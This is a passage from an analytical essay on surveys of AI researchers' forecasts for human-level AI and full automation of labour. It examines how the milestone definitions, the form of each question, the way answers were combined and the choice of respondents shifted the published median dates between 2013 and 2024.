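The order matters because of what it implies about beliefs. If reaching a hard milestone always means having reached an easy one, the easy one cannot come later. Write $T_{\text{easy}}$ and $T_{\text{hard}}$ for the years in which the two arrive. Then for every year $t$

$$P(T_{\text{easy}} \le t) \ge P(T_{\text{hard}} \le t)$$

and the 50% date for the easy milestone can be no later than the 50% date for the hard one.

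The ESPAI forecast in 2023 was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. If those respondents were consistent, their date for Müller and Bostrom's milestone would have been 2047 or earlier. The most-cited authors had given 2050 for it in 2013. So beliefs about the same milestone would have moved at least three years earlier by 2023, and at least eight years earlier by the end of 2024, when the ESPAI date was 2042. These are minimums because they assume the same date for both milestones.

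ESPAI's first date, 2061, does not support a similar conclusion. It is later than the early dates, but ESPAI's question was about a harder milestone, which should have a later date. The authors surveyed in 2016 could have agreed completely with the most-cited authors surveyed in 2013 and still have given a later year.

Another of Müller and Bostrom's questions gives a rough idea of how much later. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and to say how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years, or within 30. The most-cited authors' median answers were 5% and 50%. Adding 30 years to their HLMI date of 2050 gives about 2080 for machines far better than any human. (Medians do not strictly add up like this, so the date is only approximate.)

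ESPAI's standard is between the two, since it requires machines to be better than human workers but not vastly better than all of them. If the 2013 respondents had answered ESPAI's question, a date between 2050 and 2080 would have been consistent with their other answers. ESPAI's estimate of 2061 is inside that range, but its estimates of 2047 and 2042 are before it. The upper end of the range is less certain than the lower end, because ESPAI's milestone covers every task and Müller and Bostrom's covers only most professions.

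### Do respondents take in the definition?

All of this depends on respondents reading the definition and adjusting their answers to it. They do seem to adjust when they see several milestones side by side. The AGI-09 respondents expected AI to do research worthy of a Nobel Prize 15 years after it could pass a nine-year-old's school exams. In the 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, raising the threshold from 90% of tasks to 99% lengthened the expected wait from 25 years to 50.

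It is less clear that people adjust their estimates when they see only one definition. Respondents at the 2009 AGI conference gave 2040 for the Turing test, and respondents at the 2012 AGI conferences gave the same year for a milestone that is probably harder, AI that can do most professions. Either that community had become more optimistic in three years, or the change of milestone made little difference to their answers. With 21 and 72 answers, the match could also be chance.

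Some of Müller and Bostrom's respondents don't seem to have read the questions closely. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to get people thinking about what it would involve. About 30 of the 170 respondents (17.8%) ticked the option that no method would ever contribute. Yet only seven ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. Unless the others skipped the question on dates, more than 20 people said that no method would ever contribute to HLMI and then named a year by which it was as likely as not.

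The 2019 survey came closer to a proper test. New respondents got the easier definition, while 49 people who had also answered in 2016 got ESPAI's original one. The combined dates were 2060 for the easier definition and 2076 for the original, a difference one would expect if respondents took the definitions into account. But the two groups were made up of different people, and the second was small. The second group's combined date had moved by 14 years since 2016, and even that change was not statistically significant.

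*Forecasting AI Progress* describes the new respondents' estimate of 2060 as evidence of stable opinion, since the same calculation gave 2058 for the 2016 answers. That conclusion holds only if respondents ignored the change in definition. If they noticed that the milestone was now easier, unchanged views would have produced an earlier date, so 2060 would mean researchers had become more pessimistic between 2016 and 2019.

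### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

ESPAI includes a better test, because machines that could do every *task* (HLMI) should also be able to do every *occupation* (FAOL). FAOL is even slightly more lenient in one way, because it requires only that machines "could be built" to do each job, whereas HLMI requires machines that can do the tasks.

In every round, the FAOL date has been more than 50 years later than the HLMI date, although by the logic above it should be about the same or earlier. The FAOL dates up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 date comes from Portfolio.

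| Round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years | Wait for FAOL ÷ wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

Respondents in 2016 expected to wait 2.7 times as long for FAOL as for HLMI, and those in 2024 expected to wait about four times as long. This ratio has grown in every round, so although the gap in years has almost halved since 2022, the smaller gap is only weak evidence that researchers are starting to treat the two milestones as one.

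The two dates have not always moved together either. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. The choice of date therefore determines whether researchers' opinion appears stable over that period or much more pessimistic by the end of it.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that HLMI figures had been reported far more widely than FAOL figures. For example, on the results page for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts called FAOL "conceptually similar" to HLMI but left it out of the headline date, noting that it had received much later estimates in 2016. Adamczewski argues that having two separate results leaves room for selective interpretation, and he recommends a single estimate that combines both questions. His combined estimate for the 2023 survey gives a 50%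 date of 2073, although he also averaged the answers differently.

The LessWrong post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different people, so no respondent contradicted themselves. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about FAOL. But the researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views, and a gap of 69 years is far too large to be explained by which people got which question.

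If the two milestones are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently when the same thing is worded differently. Sarma and colleagues treat the gap this way. But Grace and colleagues allow that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than they seem, and they point to two other differences between the questions.

One is that only the HLMI question came with the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who got the FAOL question could allow for wars and other disasters, which would make their dates later. Adamczewski's figures for 2023 make it possible to check how much this could explain. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but gave FAOL only a 20% chance by 2051. Suppose that the two are the same event, that a disruption would prevent it entirely, and that the chance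 of a disruption by 2051, $D$, doesn't depend on how fast AI would otherwise advance. Then

$$0.20 \ge (1 - D) \times 0.50, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \ge 0.6$$

Respondents would have had to think there was at least a 60% chance that something would seriously disrupt science within 28 years. It is hard to believe the typical AI researcher thinks this, so the missing condition is at most a small part of the explanation.

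The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), people who got the FAOL version began by estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and gave dates for it, before they reached the FAOL question. Someone who has just answered 80 years for that occupation can hardly answer 40 years for all occupations. People who got the HLMI question went straight to it, without being prompted to think of the hardest task.

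If that is right, many respondents who gave dates for HLMI were probably reacting to the general idea of very capable AI rather than to "every task" taken literally. Respondents to the early surveys may have been reacting to much the same idea. The two sets of dates would then be more genuinely similar than the definitions suggest, and the argument that beliefs must have shifted toward earlier dates would be weaker.

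The spread of the FAOL answers also suggests that respondents understood the question in different ways. Adamczewski found that the probabilities they gave to FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. There was no such split for HLMI in any year. Perhaps some respondents treated FAOL as another name for human-level AI while others thought of a single occupation that might not be automated for centuries, though the survey data cannot confirm this.

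According to Portfolio, the researchers still had no clear explanation for the gap in the 2024 round.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The form of the question matters almost as much as the milestone. Adamczewski published the raw answers for 2023, before any curve-fitting or averaging. These are the medians, with the fixed-probabilities questions in the first three rows and the fixed-years questions below them:

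| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

The dashes are there because the longest period in the fixed-years question was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL.

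The researchers asked some participants for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the median answer was 20 years away. They asked others for the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years, and the median answer was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The wait for a 50% chance was therefore twice as long with the second form, although both forms asked about the same belief. Each participant got the same form throughout the survey, so few would have noticed any inconsistency.

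The combined forecasts show the same doubling. Grace and colleagues report a wait of 17 years for a 50% chance of HLMI in the fixed-probabilities form and 34 years in the fixed-years form. In the 2019 survey, people who got the fixed-probabilities form gave timelines 57% shorter. When that survey's researchers tried to predict timeline length from demographics and questionnaire features together, the form of the question was the only significant factor.

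The effect is just as clear for an ordinary job, so the vagueness of HLMI is unlikely to be the cause. Adamczewski gives the example of retail salespeople. Among respondents who named the year when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do this job, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Among those who instead gave a probability for 2043, the median was only 50%.

Nobody has established why this happens or which form gives better forecasts. Naming a year may encourage people to take the technology's arrival for granted, while giving a probability may remind them that it might not arrive in time.

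All the early surveys that asked for probabilities used the fixed-probabilities form, which produces earlier dates. ESPAI's combined dates include both forms, so some of the increase from around 2050 to 2061 must come from adding a second question that earlier respondents weren't asked. Changing the milestone from "every task" to "all occupations" had an even larger effect, moving the median answer within the fixed-probabilities form from 20 years to 70.

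The fixed-probabilities questions also differed in a smaller way. Müller and Bostrom asked "by what year" and offered a menu of calendar years and a box for "never". ESPAI respondents enter a number of years in an empty field. People with no firm view are likely to choose round numbers in both cases, but a stock answer of "20 years" means a later date in each new survey, unlike a stock answer of 2050.

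ESPAI's answer field also has no "never" option, so anyone who doubts that the milestone will ever arrive has to leave it blank or type a very large number. Some evidently typed a very large number, because the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL in the 2023 survey was about 784,000 years.

### Conditions, and questions without probabilities

Müller and Bostrom's HLMI question and ESPAI's both include a condition that rules out disasters. This condition makes dates earlier because it removes some of the ways AI could fail to arrive, but it cannot explain the difference between the two surveys' dates, since both questions have it.

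The other early surveys had different conditions. Sandberg and Bostrom asked the Winter Intelligence respondents to assume that no global catastrophe halts progress. This excludes fewer problems, since a long recession or a cut in research funding is not a global catastrophe. Kruel's interviewees had to assume no catastrophe and "beneficial" political and economic development. This was the most favourable condition in any of the early surveys, and his interviews also produced the earliest median, 2035. But his milestone was arguably easier, and about half of his interviewees worked on AGI, so it is impossible to tell how much the condition contributed to the earlier median. AI Impacts lists no condition for the AGI-09 question.

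The surveys that asked for a prediction without a probability are the hardest to compare with the others. Some were worded in a way that suggests a date earlier than the 50% date. The organisers of AI@50, for example, asked for "the earliest" that machines would reach the milestone. Taken literally, that means the first year in which it might happen, which is closer to a 10% date. Even so, 81% of the voters chose more than 50 years or never.

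William Bainbridge's question in 2005 was lenient in a different way. He asked when the computing power and scientific knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" would exist, which could happen before anyone built one. His respondents' median answer was still 2085, decades later than in the early surveys that asked for probabilities. A more lenient question should get an earlier answer, so adjusting for the wording would move the results of both these surveys even further from the 2040s.

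## Do the medians agree when they are calculated the same way?

Each early survey's median date is the year given by its middle respondent, while the ESPAI researchers took theirs from a combined forecast. Both are reasonable ways to summarise a group, but they can give dates decades apart from the same set of beliefs.

### From three answers to one date

The curve that the ESPAI researchers fit to each respondent's three answers is a gamma distribution, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It starts at zero on the day of the survey and has a long tail of late dates. Its cumulative form, the chance that respondent $i$ gives to arrival within $t$ years, is

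$$F_i(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k_i)} \int_0^{t/\theta_i} x^{k_i - 1} e^{-x}\, dx$$

Here $k_i$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta_i$ stretches it along the time axis, and $\Gamma(k_i)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A computer searches for the values of $k_i$ and $\theta_i$ that make the curve miss the three answers by as little as possible. It measures the miss by adding up the squared differences in probability:

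$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} \left(p_{ij} - F_i(t_{ij})\right)^2$$

where $p_{ij}$ and $t_{ij}$ are the probability and the number of years in answer $j$. With only two adjustable numbers, the curve usually can't pass through all three points. For someone who gives 20, 60 and 120 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, a curve with $k = 2.5$ and $\theta = 27$ comes close, with probabilities of 8%, 51% and 89% at those years.

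AI Impacts calls the average of these curves an equal mixture because each person's curve has the same weight. The curves also make it possible to combine the two forms of the question, since years and probabilities have no common median, but curves from both forms can be averaged together.

### Five respondents and two medians

Suppose five people answer the fixed-probabilities question. Two of them give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 10 years and a 90% chance within 20 years. The other three give 20, 60 and 120 years for the same probabilities.

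In order, their answers for 50% are 10, 10, 60, 60 and 60 years. An early survey would have reported the middle answer, 60 years.

For the ESPAI date, look at the fitted curves 30 years after the survey. The two optimists are almost certain by then, at about 99%. The other three are at about 18%, because 30 years is not far past their 10% date. The average is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.99 + 3 \times 0.18}{5} \approx 0.50$$

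So the combined forecast reaches 50% after about 30 years, half as long as the middle answer. Nobody in the group answered 30 years, and both calculations use the same answers.

The dates differ because the middle answer depends only on which side of it the other answers fall. The two optimists could have said 10 years or 59 years without changing it. An average of probabilities depends on how sure each person is. Two people who are nearly certain contribute 40 of the 50 percentage points needed, so the other three need to contribute only ten in total.

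Averaging can also make the date later. Suppose instead that three people give the early answers and two think human-level AI will never arrive. The middle answer is then 10 years. But the two doubters give a probability of 0% for every year, so the average reaches 50% only when the other three reach about 83%, which takes roughly 17 years. The average can never get above 60%, so this group has no 90% date.

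Adding or subtracting the same number of years would therefore not correct every ESPAI date, because the size and direction of the difference depend on how the answers are spread.

### The same calculation before and after 2016

A fairer comparison uses the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question in every survey. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists these medians for the first ESPAI round, and Adamczewski lists them for 2023. ESPAI respondents gave a number of years, so most of the calendar dates below are the survey year plus that number.

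| Survey | Middle answer, 10% | Middle answer, 50% | Middle answer, 90% | Published 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, all groups | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2040 |
| 2016 | 2031 | 2057 | 2116 | 2061 |
| 2022 | – | – | – | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2028 | 2043 | 2073 | 2047 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 2042 |

A dash marks a missing figure. The 2016 respondents' median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years, which gives 2056, but AI Impacts reports it as 2057.

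Calculating the medians the same way narrows the gap between the 2012–13 and 2016 surveys from 21 years to 17, and the gap between the 2012–13 and 2023 surveys from seven years to three. The median estimate falls by 14 years between 2016 and 2023 with either calculation.

So the method of calculation explains only a small part of the jump in 2016. The middle answer of 2057 is still seven years later than any of the medians from 2009 to 2013. AI Impacts called this surprising, given how much machine learning had progressed since the previous survey. But it was less surprised than it might have been, because it had made the definition of HLMI more demanding, partly out of concern that earlier respondents had taken the term to mean a fairly low level of performance.

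The 2012–13 figure of 2040 is also pooled, and the answers of people at the AGI conferences heavily influenced it. The median for the most-cited authors was 2050. The 2016 figure is seven years later than that, and the 2023 figure is seven years earlier.

The closest match is between 2012–13 and 2023. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and the 2023 ESPAI respondents gave 2028, 2043 and 2073. The published combined forecast for 2023 makes the later group look far more doubtful because its 90% date is 2186. That date is about a century later than the group's median because the forecast averages the respondents' curves and also includes people who answered the fixed-years question.

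The median expected wait was 27 or 28 years in 2012–13, 40 years in 2016 and 20 years in 2023. The calendar dates from 2012–13 and 2023 agree to within three years, but the 2023 respondents expected a wait about a quarter shorter than respondents did a decade earlier, even though they were asked about a harder milestone.

A significance test partly fills the gap in the series for 2022. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers for a 50% chance of HLMI, using only people who got the fixed-probabilities question. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme answers at both ends, and found a clear difference ($p = 0.0001$). Averaging curves and mixing the two forms of question therefore don't fully explain the drop between those two rounds.

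In both years with complete figures, the published date is four years later than the median answer. If the same gap held in the other two rounds, the median answers would be about 2056 for 2022 and 2038 for 2024. The 2024 median would then be slightly earlier than Müller and Bostrom's 2040. These figures are guesses, because the gap could differ between rounds.

### Why the published date is only four years later

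The four-year difference in 2023 comes from two effects that partly cancel out. The median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was 20 years. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast for that question reached 50% after 17 years, so averaging the curves brought the date about three years closer. Adding the people who answered the fixed-years question, who tend to give later dates, then moved it from 17 years to 24.

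The fall between 2016 and 2023 appears even when no curves are used. The table shows the median answers to each version of the question, with the 2016 figures from AI Impacts and the 2023 figures from Adamczewski.

| Question | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 40 | 20 |
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 30% | 50% |
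| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 90 | 70 |

Respondents to the fixed-years question in 2016 gave HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years, or by 2056. In 2023 they gave it the same chance within 20 years, or by 2043, which is 13 years earlier. The FAOL answer also moved 13 years earlier, from 2106 to 2093, although the published FAOL date moved by 20 years. The exact match is partly luck, because respondents like round numbers and the median usually lands on one, but the change is similar whichever question one looks at.

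The gap between HLMI and FAOL is also smaller in the middle answers. It was 50 years in both 2016 and 2023, whereas the published dates were 75 and 69 years apart. Perhaps a third of the published gap therefore comes from how the researchers combined the answers, and the rest from the answers themselves.

A researcher could also apply ESPAI's method to the early answers, because Müller and Bostrom put their anonymised data online. This would mean fitting a gamma curve to each set of three answers and averaging the curves. If this changed their date by as little as it did for the fixed-probabilities answers in 2023, the result would still be close to 2040.

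### What happens to the people who say "never"?

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, two people ticked "never" when asked by what year human-level AI would have a 10% chance of existing. Seven (4.1%) did so for a 50% chance and 28 (16.5%) for a 90% chance. Leaving out these answers makes the dates earlier.

Including or excluding the seven "never" answers makes very little difference to the median 50% date. Without them, the median is the 82nd of the remaining 163 answers, ordered from earliest to latest. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all 170 falls between the 85th and 86th answers. Many of the answers are the same round numbers, so a shift of three or four places might not change the year at all.

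At 90% the effect is larger. Leaving out 28 people puts the median midway between the 71st and 72nd of the 142 dated answers. Counting them moves it up 14 places, to a year later than about 60% of the dated answers. The published 90% date of 2075 would probably be later on this basis, and so slightly further from the ESPAI respondents' 2073.

How the seven "never" answers are treated affects the mean much more than the median. Without them, the median was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Counting them as the year 5000, the latest year respondents could choose, would have raised the mean to about 2201.

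Using the mean instead of the median can even change which groups look optimistic. The AGI conference group had an earlier median than the most-cited authors (2040 against 2050), but their means were almost the same (2073 and 2072). A few very late answers in the AGI group would be enough to raise its mean this much.

Some ESPAI respondents typed "never" where the form asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with the latest date any other respondent had given in the 2022 survey, and with 100,000,000 years in the 2023 survey. The choice hardly affects the 50% date, because a respondent's curve is close to zero throughout this century whether they give a 50% chance in 10,000 years or in 100,000,000 years.

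Replacing "never" with 100,000,000 years can explain the 2023 mean answer of about 784,000 years for a 50% chance of FAOL. Around 387 people answered that version of the question, and three answers of 100,000,000 years among them would produce a mean of about 775,000 years. So the figure probably comes from three people who wrote "never", not from respondents who typed huge numbers of years.

The same method gives an estimate of how many people answered "never" for HLMI. The mean answer for a 50% chance was 1,310 years. A single "never" among roughly 857 answers would have pushed it above 100,000, so apparently nobody wrote it. For a 90% chance, the mean was 457,000 years, so about four people (0.5%) probably did. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4.1% answered "never" for a 50% chance and 16.5% for a 90% chance. Researchers may have become less sceptical in the ten years between the surveys,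 but Müller and Bostrom also gave people a "never" box to tick, which is a simpler explanation for much of the difference.

Some doubters may also have left an answer blank. Grace and colleagues excluded incomplete sets of answers because they needed three points to fit a curve, so someone who gave a year for a 10% chance but could not name one for 90% would have been left out. There can't have been many such people, because only 568 of 17,793 sets of answers (3%) were excluded as incomplete, across all the milestones in the survey. The researchers excluded another 555 because the probabilities fell over time, when the chance that a milestone has already been reached can only rise or stay the same.

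A few doubters can delay the 90% date of a combined forecast. If 8% of respondents give probabilities that stay near zero, the other 92% must average almost 98% before the combined forecast reaches 90%.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey

Adamczewski made four changes to how AI Impacts had analysed and presented the 2023 answers. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones, took the median of the curves instead of the mean, merged the HLMI and FAOL answers, and showed the range of individual forecasts. The changes differ greatly in how much they matter and in how confident he is that they are improvements.

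| Change | Effect | His confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible curves | Minimal | High |
| Median of the curves | High | Very low |
| Merging HLMI and FAOL | High | Moderate |
| Showing the range of forecasts | High | Very high |

The case against the gamma curve looks strong at first. When it can't fit all three of a person's answers, it tends to match two and ignore the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but their fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by several hundred. Adamczewski traces such errors to the squared differences, which treat a miss of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. He prefers a measure called log loss:

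$$-\sum_{j=1}^{3} \left[\, p_j \log \hat p_j + (1 - p_j) \log (1 - \hat p_j) \,\right]$$

where $p_j$ is the respondent's probability and $\hat p_j$ is the curve's. It penalises a curve heavily for being nearly certain when the respondent was not.

Yet the combined forecast hardly changed when he switched to log loss, used curves that pass exactly through all three answers, or tried other standard families of curves. He says he doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable. Another likely reason, at least for the 50% date, is that the badly fitted point in his examples was always the 10% or the 90% answer.

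The median of the curves is the middle value of everyone's probabilities for each year. For all six milestones that Adamczewski examined, it gave later dates than the mean at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones. The forecast covers a narrower range of dates because a minority of very early or very late answers no longer stretches it at both ends.

He chose the median mostly for convenience, since it gives the same result whether taken across probabilities or across years. But when opinion splits into two camps, the median can shift a lot if one person changes sides. In the five-person example, the median curve reaches 50% after 60 years. If one of the three pessimists joins the optimists, it reaches 50% after only 10 years, while the time for the mean curve falls from about 30 years to about 15. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 are split in much the same way, so a fairly small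 change in who responds could move the median a long way.

Adamczewski considered a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If one forecast is 10% and the other drops from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary average barely changes from 5.5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This is better if the person who says 0.1% has good reason to be so sure. He couldn't use the method on the full data because many of the curves are so close to 0 or 1 that a single one would determine the result.

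Adamczewski's merged 50% date of 2073 falls between the published dates for the two milestones. (When he reran the original method he got 2047 for HLMI, as published, but 2110 for FAOL instead of 2116. The FAOL forecast rises so slowly that a tiny difference in probability can shift its date by several years.)

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
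| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two equal weight. Much of the shift to 2073 comes from including the FAOL answers. Among people who got the HLMI question, at least half of those who named years gave a 50% chance by 2043, and at least half of those who named probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2063. A median of the HLMI curves alone must therefore reach 50% by 2063, at least ten years before the combined date of 2073.

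The 2073 date is a poor match for the early surveys, whose respondents never saw a question like FAOL. Comparing it with Müller and Bostrom's 2040 would suggest that researchers' estimates had moved 33 years later, when the most comparable question shows a difference of three years. The 2073 date works better as a summary of the 2023 respondents' answers to both questions. Even then, Adamczewski would rather people quoted a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of individual forecasts for 2048 ran from 1% to 60%, a far wider spread than any change of method produces.

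Ben Weinstein-Raun's December 2024 blog post for AI Impacts, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, announces Adamczewski's report and contains no calculations of its own, so it doesn't count as independent support for 2073.

The post also announced Adamczewski's open-source code. The earlier analysis had used notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. AI Impacts planned to use the new code for later rounds, so it is important to know which settings produced a published date. If the researchers kept the mean of the curves for the 2024 survey, the 2042 that Portfolio reports is directly comparable with 2047, even if they changed the type of curve. If they switched to the median, some of the five-year fall could come from that change.

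## How much did the choice of respondents move the dates?

Using the same calculation for both surveys still leaves a 17-year gap between Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and the 2057 that machine-learning authors gave in 2016. The two surveys also went to different kinds of people. Excluding just one group from the earlier survey, the people who attended AGI conferences, removes about half of the gap.

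### Who the surveys reached

Most early survey organisers found their respondents at events about human-level AI. AI Impacts classifies three of the seven samples from 2009 to 2013 as AGI conference attendees (AGI-09, Winter Intelligence and AGI-12), and about half of Kruel's interviewees worked on AGI.

The other three samples come from Müller and Bostrom, who describe them as quite different from one another. People at the philosophy conference were mostly theorists who did no technical work and often doubted claims that progress would be easy. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, was one of the main speakers. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers. The most-cited authors also worked mainly on technical AI, but they were older than the average academic and many were in the United States.

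The ESPAI researchers choose people by their recent publications, so they reach many who have no special interest in human-level AI. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought a great deal about when it would arrive.

### Are AGI researchers better informed or just more hopeful?

AI Impacts thinks AGI researchers' dates probably reflect both bias and relevant knowledge. People who expect a project to succeed soon are more likely to join it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. Both tendencies would make AGI researchers' dates too early. But AGI researchers also work on the problems closest to human-level AI, so they probably have the most relevant knowledge.

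The AGI group in the 2012–13 survey gave an earlier date than the most-cited authors and also disagreed with them about how AI would develop. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the AGI group and none of the most-cited authors selected whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a human brain in software. The AGI group also gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors gave 50%.

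One later result slightly favours the AGI group. By the end of 2024, the mainstream researchers surveyed in ESPAI gave 2042 for a harder milestone than the one the AGI group had given 2040 for. It would be odd for their date to end up so close to the AGI group's if that group had only been carried away by enthusiasm, though both groups could still be wrong.

### How 72 answers produced the 2040 median

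Members of the AGI group were the most likely to reply, so the group influenced the overall median far out of proportion to its share of the invitations.

| Group | People invited | Share of invitations | Answers | Share of answers | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference | 88 | 16% | 43 | 25% | 2048 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 20% | 72 | 42% | 2040 |
| Greek association | 250 | 46% | 26 | 15% | 2050 |
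| Most-cited authors | 100 | 18% | 29 | 17% | 2050 |

The median of a combined sample always lies between the lowest and highest medians of its groups. Without the AGI group, the median of the remaining 98 answers must therefore be between 2048 and 2050, eight to ten years later than the published figure.

The published dates of 2040 and 2061 are 21 years apart. The AGI group accounts for roughly eight to ten of those years and the change of calculation for about four. The remaining seven to nine years come from the harder definition of HLMI and everything else, including any real change of opinion.

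The choice of group also affects how the latest ESPAI date, 2042, looks. Compared with 2040, it suggests that researchers have returned to what experts thought in 2012, but it is six to eight years earlier than the dates the other three groups gave.

### The nearest early match

The most-cited authors are the best early group to compare with ESPAI's respondents, because Müller and Bostrom chose them by their publications and most of them did technical work in AI. The Greek researchers are the next best group, but they all belonged to one national association and only about a tenth of those surveyed replied.

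The two groups still differ in age. The list of most-cited authors counted citations from all years, which favours long careers, whereas the median respondent in the first ESPAI round had been in the field for six years. This may not matter much, because *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that neither citations nor years since starting a PhD predicted when respondents expected HLMI. Grace and colleagues also found no significant effect of citations or time in the field in 2023, but they split those respondents into quarters of only 36 to 65 people and could easily have missed a modest effect.

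The small number of answers is a bigger problem. With 29 people, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from roughly the tenth-earliest answer to the 20th. Müller and Bostrom's respondents disagreed by decades, so the seven-year gap between the most-cited authors' 2050 and the 2057 from 2016 may be due only to chance.

### Experts and the public

AI Impacts extends its argument about AGI researchers to AI researchers in general, who it says should know more than everyone else but also be more optimistic. Toby Walsh's 2017 survey is evidence against the claim that they are more optimistic. The non-experts' date was 2039, at least 22 years earlier than either expert group's.

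AGI enthusiasts and people outside the field gave the earliest dates, and ordinary AI researchers gave later ones, so dates do not simply get earlier as people get closer to the subject. Perhaps daily work on AI systems makes people more aware of what the systems can't do, while work on AGI in particular mostly attracts people who think it is within reach.

Walsh's survey also shows how pooling experts with non-experts can shift the median. Non-experts gave 65% of the answers. If Walsh had published one median for all 849 people, it would probably have been in the 2040s, and his survey would now seem to confirm the early dates.

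The experts' field seems to make little difference to the dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares Walsh's two expert medians with its own estimate of 2057 from machine-learning researchers, and treats the agreement as a sign that the result holds outside machine learning.

### Where respondents studied

The largest difference between groups in the whole record is between regions. In the 2016 round, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years for HLMI, and those who had been undergraduates in North America gave 74 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. These are dates of 2046 and 2090. The gap between the two countries with the most respondents was similar, with 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. (The researchers used the place of undergraduate study as a stand-in for origin, because many Asian respondents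 had since moved abroad.)

The 44-year gap between the North American and Asian estimates is more than twice the 21-year gap between the published dates for 2012–13 and 2016. The two groups differed mostly about distant events. Their estimates were less than half a year apart for automating truck driving, about ten years apart for the work of surgeons and retail salespeople, and 64 years apart for all occupations.

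This makes the early surveys harder to compare with ESPAI, because Müller and Bostrom did not ask respondents where they came from, though they do mention the many Americans among the most-cited authors. If those authors had attended North American universities, the closest 2016 comparison would be the North American date of 2090, and the change from 2050 would be 40 years instead of seven or 11. This is speculative, but it shows how much the combined date of 2061 depends on the mix of respondents.

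By 2023 the difference was much smaller. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents. The 2016 comparison used a different group, so the two gaps are not exactly comparable.

A growing share of Asian researchers could therefore have brought ESPAI's date forward without anyone changing their mind. If their share rose by ten percentage points, the combined date would move about one year earlier with the 2023 gap, or about four years earlier with the 2016 gap. That might explain a little of the change over seven years, but it can't explain the 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023, because the mix of researchers doesn't change that fast.

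### From two venues to six

In 2023 the ESPAI researchers changed the mix of respondents by adding four venues to the original two conferences: ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences; and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. If researchers who published at the new venues expected HLMI much sooner than those at the original two, the estimated date would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

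Grace and colleagues checked the effect of adding venues by comparing the 2023 respondents who had published at one or both of the original conferences, about 58% of the sample, with the rest. The two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by about three months, so the new venues explain almost none of the 13-year fall.

The two groups' estimates for FAOL were 6.3 years apart, which is more noticeable but still small compared with the 48-year fall. For most individual tasks and jobs, the difference was less than half a year.

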